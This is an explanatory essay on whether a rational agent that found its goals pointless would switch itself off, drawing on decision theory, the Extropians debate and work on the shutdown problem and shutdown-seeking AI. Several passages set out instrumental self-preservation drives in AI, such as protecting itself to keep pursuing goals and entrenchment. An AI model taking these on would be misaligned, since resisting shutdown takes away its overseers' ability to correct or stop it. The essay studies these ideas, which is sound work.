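# Would a rational agent end itself if it judged its goals pointless?

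## What is the question, and how does the argument for self-termination run?

According to an argument that has circulated since at least the 1990s, a perfectly logical agent that judged its goals pointless would switch itself off, because going on would waste effort. The argument belongs to decision theory, the study of how agents choose and ought to choose, and is related to an older philosophical dispute about whether reason alone can move anyone to act. Some writers call the idea rational suicide. The argument is about idealised agents, and anyone thinking of ending their life should talk to someone they trust or contact a crisis line.

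A very compact early version of the argument appeared in December 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, whose subscribers hoped that technology would let humanity overcome its biological limits. They were discussing a design for an artificial intelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. A subscriber who signed as Samael objected that programmers have to design a program to do something, so an AI will want nothing unless somebody gives it a goal. Brown (1998) replied that this AI would start from some initial assumptions, form its own goals as it came to understand the world, and discard any assumption it concluded was false. Samael then asked why it would want to do anything at all, and what would stop it from deciding that life is pointless and turning itself off.

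Yudkowsky (1998) answered, "Absolutely nothing." The AI was to run on what he called Interim logic, which reasons from no values at all to a provisional goal. If the programmers made an error in that logic, or the AI came to some weird conclusion, he thought the logic would most likely collapse and the AI would shut down. He regarded this as "a perfectly logical and rationally correct result", and therefore expected that the AI would be unlikely to remove the tendency from itself. Engineers call such a design fail-safe, meaning that its failures are harmless.

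Clemmensen (1998) granted that nothing stops any particular AI from deciding to end itself. But a single AI that extends itself instead would be enough to bring about the singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence that many on the list expected. Anyone who counts on self-termination to prevent the singularity therefore has to explain why every AI would end itself. The day before Yudkowsky's answer, Clemmensen had argued that different researchers would choose different goals for their machines and that at least one would choose "enhance your intelligence".

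Samael did not expect AIs to shut themselves down either. Samael expected programmers to give them strong goals that they would not think about, and offered two principles in support. The first is that an agent must have a reason to do something before it does it. The second is that an agent with an overarching goal will change its subgoals to serve that goal but has no reason to change the overarching goal itself. So an AI given the motive that painting things red is good would carry on painting. If it began to ask what its motive meant and why it had that motive, it might conclude that painting things red was no better than increasing its own intelligence. That left the question of why it would want to increase its intelligence. Clemmensen answered that greater intelligence is an obvious subgoal of almost any other goal, and that Samael had still not explained why no researcher anywhere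 would build an AI able to modify its goals. In Samael's view, the danger of self-termination arises only when an agent examines its own deepest goals.

### Agents, goals and utility

An agent is anything that chooses among actions based on what it believes and wants. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, suggests that readers who dislike talk of machines wanting things imagine an agent that merely acts as if it wants things, much as DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero acts as if it wants to checkmate its opponent. The agent in the argument is also idealised in that it makes no reasoning mistakes.

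A final goal, more commonly called a terminal goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps towards a final goal. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives fun and delicious food as examples of final goals and plastic as an example of an instrumental one. People make plastic because it is useful, and hardly anyone loves making it. In a well-functioning mind, an instrumental goal lasts only as long as it is useful.

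A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Agents rarely know for certain what an action will lead to, so the standard way to compare actions is by expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a robot has one final goal, to bring its owner hot coffee. Its utility function assigns 10 to a hot cup on the desk, 6 to a lukewarm one and 0 to no coffee. It can cross a busy road, which is quick but carries a 20 per cent risk that a truck will destroy it, or it can take a footbridge, which is safe but slow enough that the coffee will be lukewarm. The road has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and the footbridge has 6, so the robot takes the road. If the risk from trucks rises to 50 per cent, the road's expected utility falls to 5 and the robot takes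 the footbridge.

The robot avoids the truck because no coffee will arrive if it is destroyed, not because it is afraid. Staying intact is an instrumental goal for the robot, as it is for agents with a great many other final goals. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) draws the general conclusion that an agent should choose actions that protect it, because being destroyed, damaged or switched off leaves it less able to maximise utility. Anyone who argues that a rational agent will switch itself off has to explain why this default would not hold.

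An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. By Thornley's definition, an indifferent agent ranks each option at least as high as the other, while an agent with a preferential gap ranks neither at least as high as the other. The two can respond differently to a small improvement in one option. An agent that is indifferent between coffee and tea will prefer the tea if it comes with a welcome biscuit, but an agent with a preferential gap may still have no preference. A single utility function can represent indifference by assigning two outcomes the same number, but it cannot represent a gap. An agent that found everything pointless might be in either condition.

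### Would it, ought it, and could someone build it to?

People have used the question "Would a rational agent end itself?" to ask what such an agent would do, what it ought to do, or what designers could build it to do. Thornley's division of decision theory matches these three questions fairly well. The descriptive branch concerns how actual agents behave, and the normative branch concerns how rational agents behave. A lesser-known branch, which Thornley calls constructive decision theory, concerns how people want artificial agents to behave and how to create agents that behave that way.

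A perfectly rational agent by stipulation does what rationality requires, so asking whether it would end itself is nearly the same as asking whether it ought to. The answers can differ for a real machine, which may reason badly or have faulty wiring. How to build an AI that shuts itself down is a separate engineering question. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) describes an AI with shutdown as its goal. Designers who worry that an AI might learn to hack could give it the goal of pressing a shutdown button, and keep the button in a safe that can be opened only by breaking cryptographic codes. The AI would have to do useful work for them before each attempt to open the safe. It would keep working until it learned to hack, then open the safe and shut itself down. Such an AI ends itself because shutdown is its goal, without having to judge anything pointless, so the example has little bearing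 on the argument from pointlessness.

Yudkowsky's short answer of 1998 combines all three questions. He predicts that shutdown is the most likely result of an error, judges that shutting down is rationally correct for the AI, and claims that it makes the design fail-safe, which is a matter of engineering. Clemmensen's reply concerns only what to expect from AIs as a group. One self-extending AI would be enough to start the singularity, even if by the strictest standards of logic it ought to have stopped, which is a problem for anyone who hoped to rely on self-termination as a safeguard. The reply doesn't address whether the AIs that did terminate would be reasoning well.

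### Stopping, idling, pausing and ending

Samael's phrase "turning itself off" here means self-termination, in which an agent deliberately and permanently ends its own operation. This is more drastic than dropping one goal for another, as the coffee robot might do by going to recharge after its owner has left for the day. It is also more drastic than idling, where the agent keeps running but does nothing, or pausing, where something such as a timer or a colleague with a key can start it again. Obeying an off switch is different too, because the person who presses the switch initiates the shutdown. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a mathematical treatment of idealised learning agents, models death as a state in which the agent's reward is zero, where reward is the number whose total the agent tries to maximise.

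Idling and self-termination are particularly easy to confuse because an observer sees no activity in either case. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that any superintelligence designed by humans, rather than produced by evolution, will eventually become inert. His toy example is a program that solves a sliding-tile puzzle. An ordered grid is worth 100 points and each move subtracts one, so a two-move solution scores 98. Suppose the program finds a way to rewrite its utility function so that every state of the grid is worth infinity. No move can then improve its score, so it leaves the tiles alone. Menezes takes this to hold for any intelligent system bound by a utility function. Even if that generalisation is right, it shows only that such systems become inert. Nothing in the example would lead the program to delete itself, and the program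 has not judged its goals pointless, since it now gives every state the highest possible value.

Writers on the Extropians list did not always distinguish shutting down from lapsing into quiescence. Yudkowsky has the AI do both in a single paragraph, as though they were the same. Delaney (1999), in *The Future and Nihilism*, came closer to the distinction the following September. His correspondent had suggested that superintelligences might disassemble themselves once they had shown existence to be pointless. Delaney accepted this possibility but added that they might instead stay as they were and keep trying forever to verify that they were right. The correspondent replied that after a billion years of thought without finding a philosophy to live by, there would not be much point in another ten billion. Delaney allowed that this could well be correct, and that a time might come when one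 says that it isn't going to work.

People who accept that life is pointless can still disagree about what follows, and a defender of self-termination needs to explain why the agent would end itself rather than do nothing.

### The argument step by step

Nobody in the thread of 1998 wrote the argument out in full. In its strongest form it seems to need something like the following:

1. A rational agent acts only for reasons, and its reasons come, in the end, from its final goals.
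2. The agent has concluded, correctly, that all of its final goals are pointless and will remain so.
3. Acting spends resources such as energy, time and computation, and so does merely staying switched on.
4. To spend resources on something pointless is to waste them.
5. A rational agent avoids waste.
6. So the agent stops acting, and it also stops keeping itself switched on.
7. Since its goals will never regain a point, it has no reason to preserve a way of starting again. So it stops for good.

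Step 1 is close to Samael's first principle, that one must have a reason to do something before one does it. Step 1 adds that reasons come from final goals, so instrumental goals cannot exist without final ones. The coffee robot avoids trucks for the sake of the coffee. If the coffee no longer matters, and nothing else does, the robot has no reason to avoid trucks, so the usual default in favour of self-protection no longer applies.

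The argument depends heavily on step 2, and each of the step's qualifications is necessary. The agent must be right that its goals are pointless, because otherwise the conclusion would be about what follows from an error, as in Yudkowsky's case of a fault in the Interim logic. "All" is necessary because a single remaining final goal, even one as slight as painting things red, would give the agent a reason to continue existing. The pointlessness also has to last, because if there were a fair chance of finding a point later, waiting could be sensible, and Delaney's superintelligences would be reasonable to keep checking their result.

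Steps 1 and 2 together imply that the agent has no reason to do anything. The steps about resources turn this lack of a reason to go on into a reason to stop. A computer that does nothing still draws power, so if saving resources is a reason to avoid pointless action, it is also a reason to avoid idling. A paused agent uses fewer resources, but somebody or something has to preserve its memory and keep the timer going, and for an agent that is certain of step 2, using even those few resources achieves nothing. The defender therefore concludes that the agent should terminate itself permanently rather than idle or pause.

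Omohundro (2008) supports the principle that rational agents avoid waste. He argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is a tendency to approximate rational economic behaviour, which rules out throwing resources away. Another, however, is self-protection. The argument for self-termination accepts the drive to avoid waste but assumes that the pointlessness of the agent's goals would counteract its drive to protect itself.

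Wasting something ordinarily means using it up when it could have served a better purpose. Whether a given use is wasteful therefore depends on what counts as better, and this is the main point where critics suspect the argument of assuming its conclusion.

### What "pointless" might mean

The word "pointless" has at least four meanings in discussions of this kind, and they do not all support the same steps.

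Sometimes a goal is pointless because the agent cannot reach it. Mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass. An agent with that as its final goal would be using its energy for nothing, judged by the goal itself. This is good support for the claim in step 4 that the energy is wasted, at least if the agent has some other use for it. It supports step 2 less, because the fact that one goal is out of reach doesn't show that the agent's other goals are. Many goals can also be achieved in part. An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible will never have them all, but every further digit is a gain.

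A goal can also be pointless because the agent has already reached it. Once the tiles in Menezes's puzzle are in order, each further move would lose a point and could not earn any. The utility function itself penalizes effort, so the agent has a reason to avoid waste even without a general principle of thrift, and steps 4 and 5 are well supported. But it may still lack a reason to stop for good. Someone might scramble the tiles, and if the agent wants them to stay in order, not just to have put them in order once, it has a reason to stay switched on and keep watch. Even if it doesn't want that, step 2 requires it to have completed all of its final goals.

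Other goals concern something that does not exist. Imagine a robot whose final goal is to please the ghosts in an old house. Unlike the circle-squarer, which keeps failing at a well-defined task, this robot has nobody to please or disappoint. A good reasoner could discover the mistake from ordinary evidence and so reach step 2 for a goal of this kind, and the discovery will presumably be permanent. If the robot cares about anything else, the effort it spends on pleasing ghosts also looks clearly wasted. Still, the discovery affects only goals that depend on ghosts, and what the robot does next will depend on how its utility function scores a world without them, which its designers may never have thought about.

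The broadest sense of "pointless" is the one in Samael's question, where the AI concludes that there is no meaning anywhere. This is nihilism, the view that nothing is of value, so no outcome is better or worse than another. If nihilism is true, and if an agent's final goals need this sort of value to have a point, then all of step 2 follows. No final goal would have a point, and waiting would not help, because nihilism is not a claim about present circumstances alone. Its support for steps 4 and 5 is much less obvious, because an agent for which no outcome is better than another has no better use for the energy it would save by stopping.

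The argument, then, seems to take its scope from nihilism and its concern with saving resources from the more ordinary cases of goals that are finished or out of reach. Most of the disagreement is about whether the argument holds up from step 1 to step 7 under any single meaning of "pointless". Step 1 is a general thesis about reasons, so it doesn't depend on which of the four meanings is used. Neither does the claim in step 3 that running uses energy, which is a matter of physics.

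### Who has drawn the conclusion

Many people seem to have had the idea of self-termination independently, but few have defended it in print. The best example of the popular version is Ambler's *A Sentient AI is More Likely to Commit Suicide Than Genocide*, a blog post that was online by May 2024. It opens with a story set in June 2029. Google's newest AI, Olivaw, works for six days, sets records for effectiveness, and then shuts down in every Google data centre within four seconds. The engineers restore the original version, which does the same after roughly six more days. IBM has had a similar experience with a product codenamed HAL, and its working theory is that HAL became sentient and decided within a few hours to stop.

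Ambler thinks a sentient AI would enjoy itself for a while, realise the futility of its existence and end it. He expects this because the AI would suffer boredom at internet speed, recognise the limits on the functions and information available to it, and face an endless lifetime of serving humans. He adds that an AI bent on genocide would have to get hold of weapons, defeat security systems and defend itself throughout, whereas an AI that wanted to stop could just cease responding to requests. He concedes that deleting itself would be harder, because it would run into safeguards there too. Ambler says that he is guessing, like everyone else, and that AI may never become sentient.

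Apart from the word "futility", these grounds have little in common with the numbered argument. An AI that minds being bored or resents being a servant still prefers some outcomes to others. It wants to stop because its existence is going badly by its own standards, not because it has concluded that nothing is better or worse than anything else.

Sascha Vongehr gave the conclusion a more theoretical form in "Rational Suicide and Global Suicide in the Amor Fati of Modal Totality", a chapter in a 2013 anthology edited by Charles Tandy. According to the abstract, which Science 2.0 reproduces, rational agents find through decision theory that they "should" (Vongehr's quotation marks) end themselves. The abstract contrasts the existentialist idea of embracing irrationality in a leap of faith with Vongehr's view that irrationality is a condition of existing at all. He extends the argument for self-termination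 to whole societies, claiming that a harmonious society improves itself out of existence, and offers this as a solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have found no sign of alien civilisations.

The abstract also mentions "complacency arguments" that there is no reason to bother doing anything if everything possible exists anyway. These are closest to the case of the finished goal, because in such a universe anything an agent might aim at already exists somewhere. The abstract is too short to derive the view, so it is better evidence that a scholar has held the view than that the view is correct.

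On The Philosophy Forum, a discussion website, a user called schopenhauer1 proposed a version of the argument based on a lack of will rather than on pointless goals. The username refers to Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century philosopher who held that a blind striving, the will, lies behind everything living creatures do. The post describes an AI that has grown as far as it can and has intelligence but no will. With no striving to keep it going, it would see no point in maintaining itself and would shut down. The idea came from a podcast in which the physicist Sean Carroll and the host, Joe Rogan, talked about robots that get bored and switch themselves off. Another user, Marchesk, replied that existential crises come from human desires, and that an AI without such desires might not care whether anything was meaningful and might keep running indefinitely. Later in the thread, schopenhauer1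 still thought that the most logical thing for such an AI might be not to exist, but also wondered whether it would get stuck, since existing and not existing would have the same result.

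## What does a utility maximiser do when every outcome is worth the same to it?

Decision theory has a fairly exact version of schopenhauer1's worry about an AI that gets stuck. Suppose an agent's utility function is constant, assigning the same number, c, to every outcome. This is the simplest way to express nihilism as a set of preferences.

Every action then has an expected utility of c. If an action has n possible outcomes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is p₁c + p₂c + ... + pₙc, which equals c × (p₁ + p₂ + ... + pₙ), and the probabilities add up to 1. If somebody rewired the coffee robot in this way, crossing the busy road would score 0.8c + 0.2c = c. The robot would also score c for taking the footbridge, lying down in front of the truck or switching itself off.

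An action maximises expected utility if no available alternative has higher expected utility. When every outcome has the same utility, every action has the same expected utility, so every action maximises it. Expected utility theory therefore permits the agent to end itself, keep running or take any other available action.

An agent that values every outcome equally meets the four standard axioms of rationality, if only trivially, so they give no grounds for dismissing its behaviour as irrational. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences meet these axioms acts as if it maximises expected utility. *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013) puts the axioms in plain words. The agent must prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them (completeness), and its preferences must not run in circles (transitivity). The other two axioms, independence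 and continuity, concern gambles.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory excludes the wholly indifferent agent, because his axiom P5 requires the agent to prefer at least one option to another. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), P5 is arguably not a requirement of rationality. Savage wanted to infer people's beliefs from their preferences, and he couldn't do that for someone with no preferences. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, finds similar conditions in the theories of Frank Ramsey and Richard Jeffrey.

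The monk in Elliott's title comes from a 2007 paper by Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek. The monk looks across a valley and believes the mountain on the other side is Everest, but he won't bet on it because he is indifferent among all things. A common objection is that he would surely prefer an end to suffering over a kick in the shins. Elliott sees no obvious contradiction in having no preferences, but thinks arguing about it is pointless because his own case doesn't depend on the monk. Elliott also imagines two such monks, Zee and Zed, who have different beliefs. Under most decision theories their preferences are still identical, because beliefs affect preferences only through what the agent wants.

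Total indifference is a problem for the argument from pointlessness. A wholly indifferent agent would not prefer shutting down to anything else, even if it learned that it uses as much electricity as a small town or that its goals will never have a point again.

### What breaks the tie

When all of its options tie, a utility maximiser still does something, even if it only keeps running. What it does depends on a tie-breaking rule, which the utility function does not supply. A simple program might go through a list of options and keep the first one with the highest score. It would then shut down only if "shut down" came first on the list. If the rule were instead to continue the current activity, the program would keep running.

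The case for expecting self-termination is probably strongest if the agent breaks ties at random. Suppose it picks at random from a hundred options at every step, and one of them is permanent shutdown. The chance that it is still running after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. After 500 steps it is below 1 per cent. Given enough time, the agent will almost certainly have ended itself, because it keeps picking until it picks shutdown. But this happens only because the random choice is repeated and shutdown is irreversible. The agent has no more reason to shut down on the step when it does so than it had on any earlier step.

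Philosophers have long used the story of Buridan's ass, which stands midway between two identical bundles of hay, to discuss ties. Gottfried Leibniz held that an absolutely indifferent will does not act. *God's problem of multiple choice*, a 2005 article, quotes his view that the ass would starve if the case were possible, although he doubted that such indifference ever exists. If Leibniz was right, a wholly indifferent machine would presumably idle rather than switch itself off, because switching itself off is also an act.

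Other philosophers think that agents can easily choose between tied options. *What can we Learn from Buridan's Ass?* (2012) argues that choice is possible when no option is better than the others, and that it is perfectly reasonable to choose without a sufficient reason. A passage on the website Information Philosopher makes the same point with everyday choices, such as which letter to open first. If people had to wait for a reason each time, they would get almost nothing done.

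Edna Ullmann-Margalit calls selecting among equally valued options "picking", as opposed to "choosing", which is done for a reason. Her example is a guest who may take only one candy from a bowl of seemingly identical ones. In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification, and that each is as desirable as the other in the right circumstances.

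The guest, however, would rather have a candy than none, and the ass would rather eat than starve. Ulatowski, in *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan's Ass*, includes this kind of preference in the definition of the problem. The agent has no preference between x and y, but prefers having one of them to having neither, which gives it a reason to pick. A wholly indifferent agent lacks that preference, so by its own standards it is no worse off if it stays stuck. It could pick shutdown without making a mistake, but it has no reason to pick anything.

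### Why "worth zero" does not mean "worse than stopping"

Utility functions have no level, not even zero, at which an agent should end itself. Self-termination may appeal partly because saying that life is worth nothing to an agent makes it sound as though the agent has reached such a level.

Arbital's *Utility function* uses the example of an agent that assigns 8 to chocolate ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 0 to no ice cream. Adding 5 to all three numbers, or doubling them, wouldn't change any of the agent's choices. The same holds for gambles. If every utility u becomes a × u + b, with a greater than zero, an action with expected utility E now has expected utility a × E + b, so the best action stays the same.

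If we subtract 10 from each of the coffee robot's utilities, hot coffee is worth 0, lukewarm coffee −4 and no coffee −10. The road then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−10) = −2 and the footbridge has −4, so the robot still takes the road. Nothing it can achieve is worth more than zero, but it has no reason to stop, because stopping means no coffee, which is worth −10.

Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, does not count the zero point among the real facts about an agent's utilities. Temperature in Celsius is similar, since zero marks the freezing point of water and not an absence of heat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, utilities by themselves show only how options compare with one another. Two people who prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, could have the same preferences even if the options range from living hell to a dream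 come true for one of them and only from bad to quite bad for the other.

Constant utility functions all describe the same preferences, whether they assign 0, 100 or −100 to every outcome. As far as choice is concerned, an agent that finds everything worthless is therefore the same as one that finds everything equally wonderful. Menezes's puzzle program rewrote its utility function to make every position infinitely valuable, so, like a nihilist, it has no preference between positions.

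An agent that values every outcome at zero has no reason to prefer stopping to running. Stopping would be better only if being switched off were worth more than zero, or running were worth less. Either would be a preference between outcomes, so the utility function would no longer be constant. Some models of reward-driven agents give zero a fixed meaning by stipulating that a dead agent receives a reward of exactly zero, but utility in general has no such fixed zero.

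### Adding a cost of effort

A defender of the argument might object that a constant utility function leaves out the effort of running, which is step 3. Suppose an agent plans over ten time steps and subtracts points for effort. It subtracts 5 points for each step it works and 1 for each step it idles. If it shuts down, it subtracts 3 points once, for closing files and powering off, and nothing afterwards. The table shows the total value of each option, depending on how much the agent values a step of completed work.

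| Course of action | Work worth 0 a step | Work worth 4.8 a step | Work worth 6 a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for ten steps | −50 | −2 | +10 |
| Idle for ten steps | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Shut down at once | −3 | −3 | −3 |

When the work is worth nothing, shutting down is the best option, so no tie-breaking rule is needed. The example also supports the defender's claim that the agent should end itself and not just idle. Idling would be better over two steps, when it would lose only 2 points. The two options are equal over three steps, and after that shutting down is better by a growing margin. A pause that took 3 points to enter and a tenth of a point per step to maintain would lose 4 points over ten steps, which is also worse than shutting down.

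When a step of work is worth 6, the agent earns 60 and spends 50, so it works and gains 10. In the middle column, a step is worth 4.8, so the agent earns 48, spends 50 and loses 2. It should still work, even though the result is below zero, because the alternative is a loss of 3.

The agent in the first column has lost interest in its work, but it still wants something. It wants to spend as little effort as possible, and it wants this for its own sake, since nothing in the example depends on what it does with the effort it saves. That makes saving effort a final goal. Step 2 of the argument says that all of the agent's final goals are pointless. If saving effort is pointless too, the costs should come out of the table, and then every entry in the first column is 0 and the agent is back to breaking ties. (Whether a hidden preference of this kind makes the whole argument circular is a further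 question.)

The amount of energy that a step of work uses is a physical fact, but the robot's utility function determines whether using it loses points. Another robot might use just as much electricity and gain 5 points a step because it was built to enjoy exercise. As Arbital explains, expected utility theory doesn't require an agent to prefer chocolate to vanilla, and it doesn't require an agent to prefer a full battery to an empty one either.

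### Waste needs a better use

A defender could drop the claim that effort is unpleasant and say only that any rational agent avoids waste. In economics, the opportunity cost of using a resource is the value of the best alternative given up. Suppose the coffee robot has enough charge left for one task, and making coffee is worth 10 to it while polishing the floor is worth 4. If it polishes the floor, it wastes the charge, because it gives up something worth 10 for something worth 4. If coffee were worth only 2, polishing the floor would be a good use of the charge.

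If an agent values every outcome equally, nothing it does is wasteful, even running at full power forever, because no other use of its energy would be better. Shutting down to save energy has no advantage either, since the agent is indifferent to whether the saved energy is put to another use or never used.

Other people may well have a better use for the energy the agent consumes. The machine's owner, who pays the electricity bill, would be sensible to unplug it, but the reason to do so comes from the owner's preferences. If the agent shut itself down to save its owner money, it would still care about its owner, so not all of its goals would be pointless.

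The closest thing to a ban on waste in decision theory is probably the money pump, an argument for transitivity. crazy88 illustrates it with a reader choosing among three novels. She prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, so she will trade z for y, y for x, and x for z, paying a cent for the last trade. After a billion rounds she has the novel she started with and ten million dollars less.

This looks like waste, and it counts against the reader's preferences because she ends up worse off by her own standards. The argument assumes that she would rather keep her money. A wholly indifferent agent might also hand over ten million dollars a cent at a time, but it would be no worse off by its own standards, so the money pump doesn't show that it acted irrationally.

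### The "trivial utility function" in people

Some people have described their own moods as something like a constant utility function. *Strategies for dealing with emotional nihilism*, a post on the online rationality forum LessWrong, describes times when its author doesn't care about anything. The author compares the feeling to a utility function that is zero everywhere, so that getting a job offer or making someone smile is worth nothing. The author had never managed to argue their way out of this state and thought it perfectly coherent, since a function that is always zero is still a function.

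The mathematics is right, but commenters doubted that it described anybody. Vladimir Nesov pointed out that people in this state don't act randomly, and most still look after themselves a little. The author accepted this and suggested that the utility function might be flatter than usual but not completely flat. Another reader said he eats food rather than scrap metal even when pretending to take nihilism seriously. One commenter described considering the usual activities, caring about none of them, and doing nothing because that was easiest. The reply was that such a person still prefers what is easy, the same preference that led to shutdown in the ten-step example.

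An agent with a constant utility function can behave randomly or regularly. If it broke ties by habit, it could eat breakfast every day without preferring breakfast to anything else, so orderly behaviour does not quite prove that an agent prefers some outcomes to others. The post itself provides stronger evidence. It describes the state as unpleasant and recommends food, sleep, exercise and company as ways out of it, and somebody who wants to get out of a state prefers at least one outcome to another.

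Flattening a person's utility function by shrinking every utility to a tenth of its size would not change their choices, because multiplying by a positive number never does. Their choices can change only if the things they used to enjoy lose value while effort stays as unpleasant as before. In the ten-step example, suppose the value of work falls from 6 a step to 3 and the effort still subtracts 5. Working then totals −20, which is worse than idling at −10. This seems to fit the author's description of a state in which the best things seem empty and motivation fades, but a person in that state still has plenty of preferences. The author was writing about a mood and said so when a commenter asked whether the subject was nihilism or depression. The post is therefore weak evidence about what an idealised agent would do if it had no preferences.

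### When there is no ranking at all

So far the agent has ranked its outcomes as equally good. An agent that found everything pointless might instead have no ranking between them, a condition that Thornley's term "preferential gap" covers. Whether this is possible depends partly on what a preference is. Some economists identify preferences with choices, and on that view every choice reveals a ranking, so there are no gaps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists treat preferences as judgements that explain choices, and many of them hold that rationality doesn't require a judgement about every pair of options. For example, a reasonable person might have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty.

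Philosophers often represent an agent with gaps in its preferences by a set of utility functions instead of one. The agent prefers one option to another only if every function in the set assigns it higher utility. For example, an agent might have two functions, A and B, and three options.

| Option | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 | 3 |
| Shut down cleanly | 4 | 6 |
| Shut down and corrupt the owner's files | 2 | 5 |

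Many decision theorists accept that an agent should not take an option if some alternative is at least as good on every function and better on at least one. This rules out corrupting the files, because a clean shutdown scores higher on both functions, but it permits either carrying on or shutting down cleanly. If the agent had no rankings at all, then for any two options, the first would score higher on one function in its set and the second would score higher on another, so the rule would exclude nothing. Self-termination would then be permissible but not required, as it is for the wholly indifferent agent.

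Some theorists add rules to narrow the choice. Maxmin, a very cautious rule, selects the option whose lowest score is highest. The lowest score for carrying on is 3 and the lowest for a clean shutdown is 4, so maxmin favours shutting down. A less cautious rule takes a weighted average of each option's lowest and highest scores. It favours carrying on unless the lowest score gets more than 80 per cent of the weight.

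This does not support self-termination. Adding 5 to every score in function B doesn't change the preferences B represents, but it raises the lowest score for carrying on to 8 while the lowest for a clean shutdown stays at 4, so maxmin then favours carrying on. Using a rule that compares scores across utility functions requires a reason to put them on a common scale, and an agent that found everything pointless would struggle to give one.

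Gaps can also lead an agent into trouble that indifference does not. Suppose the agent in the table is about to shut down cleanly. Somebody offers to let it carry on instead, and it may accept because it doesn't rank the two options. It is then offered a shutdown that corrupts the files in place of carrying on. It doesn't rank these either, since carrying on scores higher on function A and the shutdown scores higher on function B. If it accepts again, it ends up with something worse on both functions than the clean shutdown it gave up. crazy88 cites a 2005 result by Michael Mandler, who showed that an agent can avoid such losses by letting its current choices depend on its earlier ones. An agent that remembers giving up a clean shutdown can refuse the one that corrupts the files and carry on.

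## When would a goal-driven agent choose to end itself?

An agent that prefers some outcomes to others doesn't usually need a tie-breaking rule to decide whether to end itself, and in most cases it should keep going. Like the coffee robot avoiding trucks, most agents have an instrumental reason to survive, because they can't pursue their goals after they stop existing. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that this can hold even for an agent that doesn't value survival for its own sake. Humans often seem to value survival for its own sake, but designers could build a machine that didn't.

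The strength of this reason depends on how much the agent's survival raises the chance of achieving its goal. Suppose the coffee robot assigns a utility of 10 to its owner having hot coffee tomorrow and 0 to any other outcome. If it stays on, the chance of hot coffee is 90 per cent, for an expected utility of 9. If it switches itself off, the owner still has a 40 per cent chance of making some, for an expected utility of 4. Staying on is better by 5. But if the owner has a second robot that is just as reliable, the first robot's survival makes no difference to the coffee. And if the first robot keeps getting between the second one and the kettle, it may do best to switch itself off.

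Bostrom claims only that agents have this instrumental reason under a fairly wide range of conditions. He discusses an important exception, a software agent that can copy itself, which may care little whether any particular copy survives. It needs something with its goals to carry on, so protecting those goals is more fundamental than protecting itself. If two copies of a program slowed each other down by sharing a computer, one of them might sensibly delete itself.

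An agent that has achieved its goal may still have a reason to survive. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can check that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications, then check again. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent keeps checking as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. Goldstein and his co-author, Pamela Robinson, call this kind of behaviour entrenchment. In their example, an agent that wants at least a thousand paperclips has made a million and is 99.999 per cent confident that it has succeeded. Because it still isn't certain, switching itself off would mean giving up the chance to correct a mistake.

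This is a problem for the version of the argument from pointlessness that relies on finished goals. An agent that never becomes certain it has finished never quite reaches step 2, the conclusion that all of its goals are pointless. A penalty for each test would eventually make the agent stop testing, but an agent that wants to avoid the penalty still cares about something.

### Death as missing probability

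We can say more exactly when ending is better than going on for agents that pursue reward. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter do this for AIXI and two close relatives in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learner that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and initially gives simpler ones more weight. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected total future reward, which no real computer could calculate exactly.

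AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict what the agent will perceive next. Some of these programs stop producing predictions, and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance, so AIXI has to keep them. As a result, its probabilities can add up to less than one. For example, it might give a probability of 0.6 to seeing a green light next, 0.3 to a red light, and 0 to anything else.

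Martin and colleagues propose treating the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. In their framework, an agent is a rule for turning a history of perceptions into an action. If the agent stops receiving perceptions, it can't act again, and it seems natural to call that death.

They compare this with a second model, in which death is a state that the agent can never leave and that gives the same reward at every step. They prove that the two models are equivalent for a reward-maximising agent if that reward is zero. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to a green light and 0.3 to a red one, leaving a gap of 0.1, and expects future rewards totalling 5 after green and 2 after red. Its expected total is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.6. Filling the gap with a death state adds 0.1 × 0, so the total is still 3.6. The agent therefore behaves as if death had a reward of zero,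 although its designers never gave death a value.

Two further theorems concern an agent that already knows how its environment works. If its rewards are never negative, it won't take an action that leads to certain death, because that action is worth zero and another is worth more. If its rewards are all negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available, because every action that keeps it alive is worth less than zero.

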